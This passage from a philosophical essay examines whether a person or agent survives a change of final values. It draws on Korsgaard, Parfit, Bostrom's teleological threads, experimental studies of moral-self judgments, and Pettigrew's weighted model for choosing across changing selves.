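But a woman who can't act against a love while she has it may still survive its loss. Frankfurt treats Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet could sail to Troy, as in effect sacrificing himself. Yet in Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon comes home ten years later and his wife kills him, partly to avenge Iphigenia, and nobody suggests that he is a different man from the one who sacrificed her. Talk of "betraying oneself" also normally implies that the same person is still there afterwards to regret it.

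Some people may also have no such core. Frankfurt argued that unless we discover limits to what we can care about, our decisions will be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. John Davenport rejects this argument in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*. If he is right, a person could be fully autonomous without having any value whose loss would count as the end of them.

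### One life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) supposes, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes you identical to whoever will have your body's experiences next year, and then asks what makes you one person even now. Her answer starts from action. Your desires conflict, but you have only one body to act with. A man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain once tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her off with the other. Because the two halves shared a body, they had to agree before he could do anything effectively. People also think of themselves as choosing between their desires for reasons, rather than waiting to see which one wins, and so they identify with some principle or way of choosing.

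The same need for unity extends over time, because careers, friendships and most other things people care about take years. Whoever acts with your body today needs the cooperation of whoever acts with it later. Korsgaard concludes that having one life to lead makes someone one continuing person, rather than the other way around, as we normally assume.

The young Russian expects no cooperation from the man he will become and plans against him, which might suggest that they are two agents. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes this suggestion about Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never cares about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes she minds pain as much as anyone. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for next Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel,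 so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Street is tempted to say that two agents are at war in one body. Petersen adds that if you picture a future version of yourself with fundamentally different final goals, you are arguably picturing a different person.

However, planning against oneself is too common to show that two agents are involved. People put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom because they expect to want to stay in bed, and Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens. If every such plan required two agents, most people would be several agents in a single day. Hortense would also have to stop existing every Monday at midnight and come back on Wednesday with a clear memory of the operation.

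Korsgaard thinks a person can survive a change of values. She writes that "you are not a different person just because you are very different." In her view, even drastic changes preserve identity if they result from the person's own actions, or from reactions for which the person is responsible, but not if wholly external forces impose them. She compares a person to a state, which she understands as a group of citizens who have adopted a way of making decisions together. Such a state could presumably reverse all its policies through its own procedures and remain the same state, but it might cease to exist if a foreign army imposed those policies.

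On this view, Daniel survives if he takes the cult's drug because he has thought about it and wants to believe, but not if the cult slips the same drug into his tea. The man who wakes up might have the same memories and values in either case, and he couldn't tell by introspection whether he had chosen the drug. This objection isn't decisive, since a painting's history can make it a forgery even if nobody can see the difference. It is harder to say whether Daniel survives if he is drugged secretly but later reflects on his new faith and endorses it. Korsgaard allows that endorsing a desire that simply arose in you makes it more truly your own. But Daniel would be endorsing his faith by standards that came with the drug.

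On Korsgaard's account, whether the Russian is still the same man depends on how he lost his ideals. If he argued himself out of socialism, he is. If a comfortable life gradually weakened his ideals without his noticing, it is less clear whether he is the same man, and she leaves similar cases open, such as people changed by a tragedy. So her account doesn't support the young man's claim that he would be gone if he lost his ideals in any way at all.

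### Teleological threads

A person's body, memories and aims can't be separated and traded, so we seldom have to choose which of them makes someone the same person. Bostrom considers software agents that could move between machines, make exact copies of themselves, swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities. A population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of distinct persons. He suggests that, for some purposes, we might do better to divide such a population into *teleological threads*, distinguished by their final values rather than by bodies, memories or abilities. Keeping the same final values could then be a key part of an agent's survival.

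Suppose the clip maker and the tack maker trade machines overnight and also exchange all their memories. In the morning, the program on the first machine has memories of making clips but the goal of making only tacks, and the program on the second has memories of making tacks but the goal of making only clips. A merchant selling clip wire should go to the second machine, because the program there has the goal of making clips. An investigator asking about last week's accident at the clip factory should go to the first, which now has the memories of it. An engineer replacing a faulty fan should go to the machine that contains the fan, whichever program is running on it. Bostrom's qualification "for some purposes" matters because each of these choices is right for a different purpose, whereas numerical identity doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

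A thread can also contain many agents at once. If the clip maker runs a thousand copies of itself, they all belong to one thread, but each copy is a separate agent. Korsgaard denies that simultaneous copies of someone would make up one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. A thread in this sense is more like a group with shared values than a single agent. Threads still fit the forum commenter's idea of a "natural successor" well. Uploads that argue about concrete issues but share the original's final values would belong to the original's thread, and a successor with altered final values wouldn't.

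Threads also work best for agents whose goals aren't about themselves. Two copies of the clip maker both want there to be more clips, but if a man wants above all to be rich, two copies of him want different things, because each wants the money for himself. We can't use that man's values to work out which later person is him, because we have to know who he is before we know what would satisfy those values.

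Petersen argues that the threads of shared goals have no sharp boundaries. Almost no goal is fully specified, so a machine that wants paperclips has to decide, for example, whether staples count. In Petersen's account, it decides by looking for the most coherent fit among its aims and beliefs. Until it has done so, there is no fact about how far it shares a thread with its designers or with other agents that are still working out their goals. It will also find no real difference between its future self making the clips and a separate descendant making them. Petersen also argues that such a machine would end up taking everyone's goals into account, but thinks there is only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical.

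The point about sharp lines doesn't depend on that conclusion. The most likely exception is Petersen's machine with a precisely specified clip, so threads would be clearest for the simplest agents. People are at the other extreme, since they spend much of their lives working out what they want. If there are no sharp lines between their goals, we can't use those goals to draw sharp lines between persons.

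### The stranger who shares your values

A woman you have never met could value exactly what you value, to the same degree, and still not be you. If you died tonight, she would still support your causes, but you couldn't expect to have her experiences tomorrow. So sharing someone's values can't be enough to make you that person.

Defenders can reply that a later agent is the same one only if it has its values *because* the earlier agent had them. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* makes a similar point about intentions. Sarah intends to read the complete works of Aristotle but gives up the idea. A year later Brian, who has never had anything to do with her, reads them all. He does what she intended, but her intention played no part in his doing it.

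Yet a causal link between their values isn't enough to make two agents the same. Suppose the young Russian converts a friend so thoroughly that the friend ends up with all his values. The friend has them because the Russian did, but they are still two people. The chapter adds that the connection has to operate inside one person's psychology. In its second story, a fanatical admirer of Aristotle hears that Sarah has given up and forces her to read the books on pain of death. Her old intention helped to cause the reading, but only through the fanatic, and her motive now is to stay alive.

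This condition rules out the friend, who became a socialist through conversation, but it should still allow an upload of the Russian made by a scanner. Unlike the conversation, the scanner also transfers the Russian's memories, skills and unfinished plans. If that is why the upload has a better claim than the friend to be the same agent, shared values aren't enough even with the right cause, and defenders need the rest of a person's psychology to distinguish a successor from someone he merely persuaded.

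### Converts, children and remorse

People who have changed their values usually say "I changed". Petersen observes that when Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer cheer to cash, we think that he has changed his fundamental values and is better for it. If the change had instead replaced a miser with a different, generous person, nobody would have improved.

Defenders can answer that people also say the opposite. Parfit quotes a passage in which Proust's narrator dreads losing the people he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day stop minding. He calls such indifference "in a real sense the death of ourself", followed by a resurrection in a different self. Ordinary speech therefore doesn't settle the matter.

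Childhood is more of a problem. Suppose a later person must share at least half of an earlier person's final values to be the same person. At 10 a woman values A, B, C and D, at 30 she values C, D, E and F, and at 50 she values E, F, G and H. She is then the same person at 10 as at 30, and at 30 as at 50, but not at 10 as at 50. This is the problem of Reid's general again, and a chain of overlapping values would solve it. But a chain that connects the woman to her childhood will also connect the Russian to his youth, provided that his ideals were replaced gradually. Defenders could say that only mature values count, such as those she can't help having, but then she would not be the same person as the 10-year-old, who had no mature values.

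A person also remains guilty of what he did before his values changed. Parfit imagines a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve to be punished, and compares a criminal's later self to a sane accomplice, who may have had only a small part in the crime. But the old man confesses to the crime as his own, which he couldn't do for a crime his brother had committed, even if he were ashamed of it. Remorse also often depends on a change of values. Someone who used to enjoy brawling feels remorse because he has come to hate violence. If that change had made him someone else, he would have stopped being guilty just when he gained a reason to feel guilty.

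Perhaps the old man feels responsible much as citizens feel responsible for what their country did before they were born. That makes his guilt understandable, but it doesn't explain why he feels it so much more keenly than anyone else who deplores the brawl. Defenders can explain gratitude more easily. A convert can be grateful to the aunt who brought up his earlier self, just as an heir can be grateful to someone who saved the family estate a century ago.

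Finally, values come in degrees. Suppose the Russian's commitment to socialism falls steadily from full strength at 20 to nothing at 40. If he ceases to exist when it drops below half, that happens just after his thirtieth birthday, on a day when he feels much as he did the day before. Defenders can point out that memories fade too, and that Parfit's surgeon could replace a man's body a few cells at a time. Any view that bases identity on something gradual has this difficulty. But someone who follows Parfit and asks only how closely the younger and older man are connected has given up the claim that the husband is simply someone else.

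### Necessary but not sufficient

The stranger objection counts only against the claim that shared values are enough to make a later agent the same one. A more careful defender could say that a later agent is the earlier one only if it has kept the earlier one's central values, has them because the earlier one did, and remembers the earlier one's life.

| Later person | Has the young Russian's values | Has them because he did | Remembers his life |
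|---|---|---|---|
| A like-minded stranger | Yes | No | No |
| The friend he converted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Himself in middle age | No | No | Yes |
| A single upload of him | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the upload meets all three conditions, so they rule out the stranger and the disciple and still exclude the altered successor. But they also imply that neither Mark nor Val is Daniel, although the two together have kept all his memories, skills and values. And they don't answer the objections from childhood and remorse, which concern people who have lost their old values but still seem to be the same people.

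Severe depression raises a further difficulty, because a woman may stop caring about anything for months and then recover. If keeping the same values is necessary for remaining the same agent, she seems to have ceased to exist in the meantime. Defenders of this view can say that her values were dormant, as people's values are during sleep. That is plausible if her values return without anyone having to instil them again, but we might not know whether they were dormant or gone until she recovered.

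Williams's argument about pain, which gives Daniel reason to fear the torture of whoever wakes up after the drug, is harder to answer. Defenders could borrow a reply from Korsgaard, who thinks that physical pain has less to do with who someone is than almost anything else in their mental life, and that our fear of it shows how strongly we identify with the animals that we also are. On this view, Daniel would still be the same animal after the drug, though perhaps not the same agent.

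This seems to be the most defensible version of the view, though anyone who holds it must concede a great deal. The agent whose values have changed is still the same living creature, with the same body to look after and the same past to remember. The Russian's wife could accept all of that about the older man and still believe that nobody is left who is trying to do what her young husband set out to do. Whether that gives her the right to refuse him is a question about authority.

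## Which changes lead people to say that someone is a different person?

The Russian's wife feels that the young man she married is gone. Philosophers often test theories of identity against reactions like hers, and psychologists have collected such reactions from several thousand people. On average, people are more likely to say that someone is no longer the same person after a moral change than after memory loss. But researchers disagree about whether they mean that the original person has ceased to exist or only that he or she has changed a great deal.

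### Moral traits and memories

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. In one version, he thinks and acts just as he did before. In each of the others, he loses his ability to recognise objects, all his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience, so that he can't judge right from wrong or be moved by anyone's suffering. Each participant read one version and then rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim hadn't changed and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, which was the only version where the average passed the neutral point of 4.

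Three of the other studies used different stories. In one, 209 people rated how much a person would change if a pill removed a single trait. In another, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and rated how likely each of his traits was to move with it. In the third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years, and rated how much each change in him would alter his true self. Higher numbers in the table mean participants thought the trait mattered more.

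| Story | Scale | Moral traits | Personality | Memories | Desires and preferences | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain operation | 1–7 | 4.8 | not tested | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Pill | 0–100 | 60.7 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| Soul in a new body | 1–7 | 4.7 | not tested | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Friend after forty years | 0–100 | 62.3 | 45.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

In the remaining study, 118 people imagined that someone's true self had survived reincarnation, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived with it. They chose honesty 89 per cent of the time when it came up. Creativity, the most popular non-moral trait, was chosen 47 per cent of the time.

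People thought losing some memories changed a person much more than losing others. In the pill study, losing traumatic memories scored 65.5, slightly more than losing empathy, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69, compared with 19 for celebrities. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memories matter to people mainly because of their connection with relationships. Similarly, Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that the more people expected a change to affect someone's relationships, the more they thought it changed who that person was.

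These studies compare memories with moral traits, which are only some of a person's final values. In the pill study, wanting to be a doctor scored 35.5 and enjoying rock music scored 29.3. The Jim who had lost every desire, and so presumably most of what he valued for its own sake, had the same average score as the Jim who had lost every memory. The results give little support to the view that a change of final values in general makes someone a different person. If Daniel stopped loving the orchestra, probably few participants would think he had become a different person. More might think so if he stopped caring whether his patients suffered. We can't infer from these results what people would say about a clip maker that switched to thumbtacks, since it would have changed its only final value without becoming morally better or worse.

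The kind of moral belief also matters. Heiphetz (2018) reports that adults think they and other people would change more by losing a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, than by losing a controversial one, such as one about abortion. This is nearly the opposite of Parfit's view, which gave more weight to the connections that distinguish one person from another. The belief about murder may seem so important because a person who lost it would alarm everyone who knows them.

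People may also care about moral traits because they think other traits depend on them. Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) argue in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* that how disruptive a change seems depends on how people think a person's features cause one another. One of Strohminger and Nichols's participants reasoned this way about memory, writing that without his memories Jim would have a different character and would "therefore" be a different person. Others may have assumed that without a conscience Jim would soon change in every other way too, although in the story he otherwise thought and acted as before.

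In a conference poster, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose propose an explanation closer to the idea of final values. They used stories such as that of Stanley, a hacker of bad moral character who is injured in an accident. They varied whether Stanley kept his purpose and whether he kept his moral character, and concluded from three studies that purpose directly affects judgments of identity but morality doesn't. If that is right, people might well think that the clip maker had become a different machine. But a poster is weak evidence against a result that Strohminger and Nichols found with five different stories.

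### Families of people with dementia

Many people have watched a relative change through illness. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses or partners, recruited through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement.

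The relatives rated the patient's symptoms and how far the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as loyalty, and 15 others, such as humour. They also answered four questions about identity, including how much they sensed that the patient was still the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average answer to that question was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life about equally, so the differences weren't simply due to some patients being more disabled.

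Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of symptom contributed to loss of identity when the others stayed the same. When relatives reported one standard deviation more moral change, they also reported 0.73 standard deviations more loss of identity. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and −0.03, effectively zero, for memory loss.

Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral change was still the only statistically reliable predictor (the paper gives its coefficient as both 0.52 and 0.56), but memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28. That could be chance, or it could be a real effect that the study had too few families to confirm. So the study doesn't show that memory loss makes no difference to whether a patient seems like the same person.

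The same relative also supplied all the ratings for each patient. A wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may therefore rate him as less loyal and less kind. Strohminger and Nichols considered whether a worsening relationship might make the patient seem like someone else, rather than the other way round, and estimated weaker effects in that direction. But they surveyed each family only once, so it is hard to tell which change came first.

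### Changes for the better and for the worse

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. He survived, but he became so much crueller that some people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often taken this to show that a large enough change seems to end a person's identity. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) asked whether people would react the same way if Gage had become kinder by the same amount.

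Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, a kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then rated whether they agreed with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed but is still the same person, or Bart, who thinks Phineas no longer exists and someone else has taken his place. On a scale from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a difference of just over a third of a standard deviation. Participants therefore agreed more with Bart when Phineas became cruel, but on average they sided with Art in both cases.

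Tobia found a similar difference with Parfit's Russian. Another 140 people read either the original story or one in which a young man who opposes socialism later wants to give his land to the peasants. The average was 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed story. This experiment is harder to interpret, because Art also said the older man could release his wife from her promise and Bart said he couldn't. Participants who thought he was the same man but that she should still keep her promise had no suitable answer. Calling the reversed story an improvement also assumes that participants approved of giving away the land.

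One explanation is that people believe in a good "true self". Heiphetz and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, in which adults said that another person's true self, the authentic part that makes them who they are, was morally good. If people think this about Phineas, they will see his true self emerging when he becomes kind and disappearing when he becomes cruel. Strohminger and Nichols add that people's own moral beliefs affect which changes they attribute to the true self. A socialist and a landowner might therefore disagree about which of the two Russians was the real one.

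The belief seems to extend beyond optimistic Americans. *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity* (De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that found it in misanthropes and in three cultures that put more emphasis on people's ties to others. People also apply something like it to themselves. Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that people think they can remain themselves more easily if they improve than if they get worse.

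This makes it harder to use these reactions as evidence about identity. In both stories Phineas keeps the same body and is kind at one time and cruel at another, and on Parfit's account the accident breaks just as many psychological connections whichever comes first. If people answer differently about the two stories, they may be judging whether Phineas has become a better man rather than whether he is the same man.

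Tobia uses Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon* to show how badly such judgments fit the logic of identity. Charlie Gordon, who has an intellectual disability, becomes brilliant after an operation and then loses his new abilities. Some commentators treat the brilliant Charlie as the real Charlie, whom his disability had hidden, and his decline as a kind of death. But if the first Charlie is the same person as the brilliant one, and the brilliant one is not the same person as the last, then the first and last Charlies are different people, even though they are very much alike. That is hard to believe as a claim about how many people there are, though the commentators' descriptions make good sense as a way of saying that a man gained something precious and lost it.

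Changes for the better also affect people's judgments of identity. In Strohminger and Nichols's pill study, curing someone of psychopathy scored 73.6, higher than the 64.3 for taking away empathy. In their study of the old friend, becoming cruel scored 71 and becoming honest scored 61, but both scored higher than any change to his memory. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral changes in either direction disrupt judgments of identity more than memory loss does. So people seem to treat any large moral change as important, and in some tasks they treat a change for the worse as more important.

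### A changed person or a new one

In *Nothing Personal*, Starmans and Bloom (2018) object that many of these experiments measure similarity, not numerical identity. They imagine Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at 20 but later robs shops and kicks dogs. People may say he isn't the same person, but Starmans and Bloom think this means only that he has changed dramatically.

Some of the measures suggest that people are judging similarity rather than numerical identity. The pill study asked how much someone would change on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, which suits similarity better. Strohminger and Nichols anticipate this objection, replying that people are willing to say that someone has partly survived. They conclude that ordinary judgments of identity can be a matter of degree. But people could equally say this because they are talking about similarity.

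In their reply to Starmans and Bloom, De Freitas and colleagues reverse Bob's story. If Bob starts out terrible and becomes kind, he is just as unlike his earlier self, yet people tend to say that he is still the same person. In De Freitas and colleagues' own data, belief in a good essence explained judgments of identity, while ratings of similarity did not. They also think that relatives who say someone has gone really do feel that only a shell remains, with the same passport and birthday, and aren't just speaking loosely. They conclude that people see moral goodness as what defines a person, and so think that someone who loses it no longer exists.

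In their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people believe the true self is good, and that this makes becoming good seem like a smaller change than becoming bad. But they argue that kindness could be the most important thing about Bob without his existence depending on it. If Bob died and surgeons put Fred's brain into his body, we would give the resulting person a new legal identity, but we don't give one to someone who becomes wicked. They compare the remark that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" with "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally.

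The reversed story shows that counting the features two people share can't explain what participants say. Urminsky and Bartels make a similar point, noting that shared features don't explain even ordinary judgments of similarity very well. But this doesn't show that participants are judging numerical identity, because they could be judging whether Bob still has what they value most in him.

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this in a better way in *One—But Not the Same*. They repeated Tobia's experiment about Phineas with 301 people and Strohminger and Nichols's experiment about Jim with 183. They kept the original questions and also asked how many people the story described, not counting minor characters such as the doctors. Someone who thinks that Phineas died and another man replaced him should answer two. The researchers excluded the few participants who answered three or more, which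 did not change the pattern of results.

| Change | Average on the original 1–7 scale (higher = less the same person) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas becomes kind | 2.65 | 93% |
| Phineas becomes cruel | 3.32 | 92% |
| Jim's mind is unchanged | 1.93 | 86% |
| Jim has no memories | 2.73 | 91% |
| Jim has no conscience | 3.22 | 93% |

Answers to the original questions followed much the same pattern as before, although the difference between losing conscience and losing memories was only half as large as in the first study and no longer statistically significant. But whatever happened to Jim or Phineas, about nine in ten participants said that there was only one person. The slightly lower figure for the Jim whose mind hadn't changed could easily be due to chance.

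De Freitas and colleagues could reply that participants were counting bodies. That might also explain why participants agreed that the man after the accident came from Brooklyn, since they could have been thinking of where his body came from. It is a less plausible explanation of why they also strongly agreed that the man who was now cruel had originally been kind and had become cruel through an accident, because a body can't be kind. They were apparently describing one man whose character had changed.

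People don't say that someone is a different person after every change. *Not the same same* (2022) reports four studies with 2,446 participants, which first used simple objects to explain the difference between being similar and being the same individual. When participants were asked which of these was at stake, their earlier reactions to personal change fit similarity better. But when somebody else's whole brain or soul replaced a person's own, most participants said that the person was now a different individual. A substantial minority disagreed, perhaps because the body was the same.

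Knobe notes that cruel Phineas is obviously still Phineas in one sense, and suggests that words for who someone is may have two senses, one descriptive and one that involves an ideal. If so, people who say that he isn't Phineas needn't be confused or exaggerating. We use "scientist" in the second sense when we say that a woman with a laboratory and a doctorate isn't really a scientist because she doesn't care whether her results are true. We still accept that she has the job. Similarly, the Russian's wife could say that her husband isn't really the man she married while accepting that, in the descriptive sense, he is.

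### Judgments as evidence about identity

Suppose some participants do mean that Phineas has ceased to exist. Tobia points out that we then have a choice. If it doesn't matter to identity whether a change is for the better, people's reactions to Gage and the Russian are partly responses to something irrelevant, and philosophers should trust those reactions less. If it does matter, we can't work out who is the same person before considering moral questions, because the answer depends on what is good.

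The second option is hard to accept because it would make the young Russian's continued existence depend on whether socialism is better than keeping the estates. The socialist and the landowner would have to settle their political disagreement before they could agree on whether he still exists. Tobia mentions a less drastic possibility, that there are several kinds of identity, so Gage might remain the same man for tax purposes but not for others. But then a judgment that depends on goodness needn't be about numerical identity.

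The experiments can therefore weaken arguments that appeal to ordinary opinion. Someone who uses such an argument to claim that an altered successor is numerically a different individual has to explain why nine people in ten counted only one man in Phineas's story. But the majority could be wrong. Locke, Parfit and the animalists all give reasons for their theories, and survey results don't show whether those reasons are good.

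Public opinion might count for more if Parfit is right that in some cases there is no further fact about whether a person survives. In those cases we would only be deciding how to use the word "same", so it would be reasonable to ask how people already use it. Even then, we couldn't learn from their usage what to care about.

Strohminger and Nichols, Tobia, and Schwenkler and colleagues also asked participants only about other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory may matter more from the first-person perspective, since a man who loses all his memories may feel more lost than his friends would notice. Williams's argument about torture depends on that perspective, which these experiments didn't test.

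## Is an agent with altered values a legitimate successor?

Calling a later agent a legitimate successor can be a claim about identity, self-interested concern or authority. Someone who agrees that the cruel Phineas is the same man as the kind Phineas may still doubt that he can claim the kind Phineas's friends. The forum commenter moved from what a rational agent would choose to who counts as its successor without saying which kind of claim they meant.

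### From refusing a change to not surviving it

Written out in full, the commenter's reasoning seems to be:

1. A rational agent would never choose to become an agent with different final values.
2. Whatever a rational agent would never choose to become is not its successor.
3. So an agent with different final values is not the successor of a rational agent.

The commenter stated the first premise and suggested the conclusion, but left out the second premise, which is the weak one if "successor" means the same individual. People survive deafness, amputation and amnesia, although they would have refused them. The pianist's reason for refusing to go deaf even depends on her surviving, because she dreads being the one who can no longer hear herself play.

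The word "never" is also ambiguous. If it means "in no circumstances", the first premise is false, because the clip maker would adopt a shared goal in return for enough extra clips. If it means "not in the agent's actual circumstances", the second premise makes identity depend on facts unrelated to the later agent. Suppose the clip maker is about to adopt the shared goal by joining an alliance with the tack maker, but an engineer installs the goal overnight first. Now suppose the engineer does the same when the tack maker has too little wire to make an alliance worthwhile, so the clip maker would have refused. The machine that starts up in the morning has the same parts, memories and goal in both cases, but by the second premise it is the clip maker's successor only in the first, because the tack maker had enough wire.

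The first premise also doesn't cover the many changes of value that nobody chooses. Defenders could revise it to say that an agent isn't succeeded by anything it would refuse to become if asked. But almost everyone would refuse to become arthritic, and old people with arthritis are still the successors of their younger selves.

Defenders could also say that values are special because an agent can't survive losing them. But if they could show that, they wouldn't need the first premise, because the agent would cease to exist even if giving up its values were rational.

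Korsgaard's work suggests another way to connect rationality with identity. She bases the unity of an agent over time on practical reasons, so perhaps a practical reason to reject a change is also a reason not to identify with the person it would produce. But the reasons Korsgaard gives, a shared body and the need for cooperation, apply as much to a later self whose values I reject as to one whose values I share.

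The preservation argument also can't be used to determine which later agent is the same as the original. Bostrom's reasons for protecting a goal are instrumental, so they depend only on how well the goal will be served, not on which agent serves it. Suppose the clip maker can either keep running and make 100 clips, or let its owner scrap it and buy a new machine with the same goal that will make 110. It should choose to be scrapped. Similarly, if Gandhi refuses the murder pill because of the murders, he has the same reason to stop anyone from giving it to a stranger.

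The commenter's idea is partly right if a successor is just someone to whom an agent has reason to leave its work. A successor with altered values will often be a poor choice, while several uploads with the original's values could all be good ones, as the commenter felt. But a like-minded stranger could be a good choice too. Shared values are also only one qualification. The clip maker might get more clips by leaving its factory to a bored but competent engineer who works for the salary than to an incompetent enthusiast. And an agent that has found a good successor may still wonder what it has to look forward to itself.

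### Giving every self a vote

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke held that a person is properly concerned for any future person to whom his consciousness will extend. So the nurse Daniel should care what happens to the cult member who will remember being him. But Daniel can't work out from this how much the cult member's values should count in a choice that affects them both.

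Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that we think of a person as a group whose members are the person's selves at different times. The present self is like a company's chief executive, who makes decisions for the whole company and will eventually hand the job on. When the members of a group value different things, whoever decides for them has to combine their values, and Pettigrew argues for a weighted average. If a possible state of the world, *s*, contains selves at times 1 to *n*, the utility to use in deciding is

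U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

where Uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time *i* and αᵢ is the weight that self receives. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The present self then works out expected utilities in the usual way, using only its own probabilities. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs because all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self uses its best estimate. A self whose values went uncounted could complain.

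Current-value evaluation is the special case in which the present self gets all the weight. Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows what happens when other selves get some weight too. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation suits her current values, but she has read that police training makes people value conformity more, and if it changes her in that way, she will be very content in the police. The table uses Pettigrew's numbers but leaves out Aneri's past self, who agrees with her present self.

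| | Present self | Later self | Average with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 18 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Aneri should join the police if the weights are equal, and go into conservation if the other weights are used. If *w* is the weight of her later self as a police officer, joining the police is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*. This is more than 6, the value of going into conservation, whenever *w* is above one quarter.

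Pettigrew points out that equal weights, though they may look fair, reward people for giving in. Suppose an activist can either reform an oppressive society, which would be worth 5 to her both now and later, or leave it alone and train herself to approve of it, which would be worth 2 to her now and 9 to her later self. With equal weights, the second option wins by an average of 5.5 to 5. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Following Parfit, he suggests that we give more weight to selves with whom we are more closely connected, including those whose values are closer to our own on the matter we are deciding. An altered successor's values would therefore still count, but they would count less the more they had changed.

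An agent's past values can also count in its present decisions. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics at a university that offered her a place partly because of that work. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her painting and country walks to teach her. Most people would think it reasonable for Roshni to consider her grandmother's wishes when deciding whether to go to university, and Pettigrew thinks Blandine may consider her earlier self's wishes for the same reason.

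The cases differ in that Roshni's grandmother never stopped valuing education, whereas Blandine did stop valuing music. Pettigrew replies that if Blandine is a series of selves, then the selves who practised never changed their minds either. They ceased to exist with their values intact, as the grandmother did. This reply takes the comparison with a group very literally. If Blandine is one person who made sacrifices for something and then stopped wanting it, it is less clear that she has let anyone down.

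Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives people little guidance because it leaves them free to choose how much weight to give the values of their different selves. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, because the retired Fernando's values are far from his current ones and so deserve less weight. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend the tenth on quirky portraits but knows that she will later prefer to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better.

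Pettigrew can allow this, since he doesn't claim to have listed everything that might affect the weights. But then the formula can represent whatever Fernanda decides, and she has to set the weights, which is the difficult part, before she uses it.

The sums also require measuring different selves' utilities on a common scale, which utility functions don't supply. If we had measured the police officer's satisfaction in units half the size, the 18 would have been 36, and the weight on her later self above which Aneri should join the police would have fallen from 25 per cent to about 12. Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to make the scales comparable, and his theory depends on his succeeding.

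Even with a common scale, how much weight Daniel gives to a later self's values is different from how much he should care about that self. Suppose he despises the cult member he will become so much that he sees no value in sparing him a toothache, and gives the cult member's values almost no weight. The formula then implies that Daniel shouldn't go to the dentist. But if Williams is right about pain, Daniel has good reason to go, because he will be the one with the toothache.

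### Advance directives

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, as "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that before her illness Margo had signed an advance directive, a document with instructions for her future medical care (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). The directive allows only palliative treatment if she develops dementia, because a life with dementia would lack things she considers essential, such as self-awareness. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask what her doctors should do if she gets pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure.

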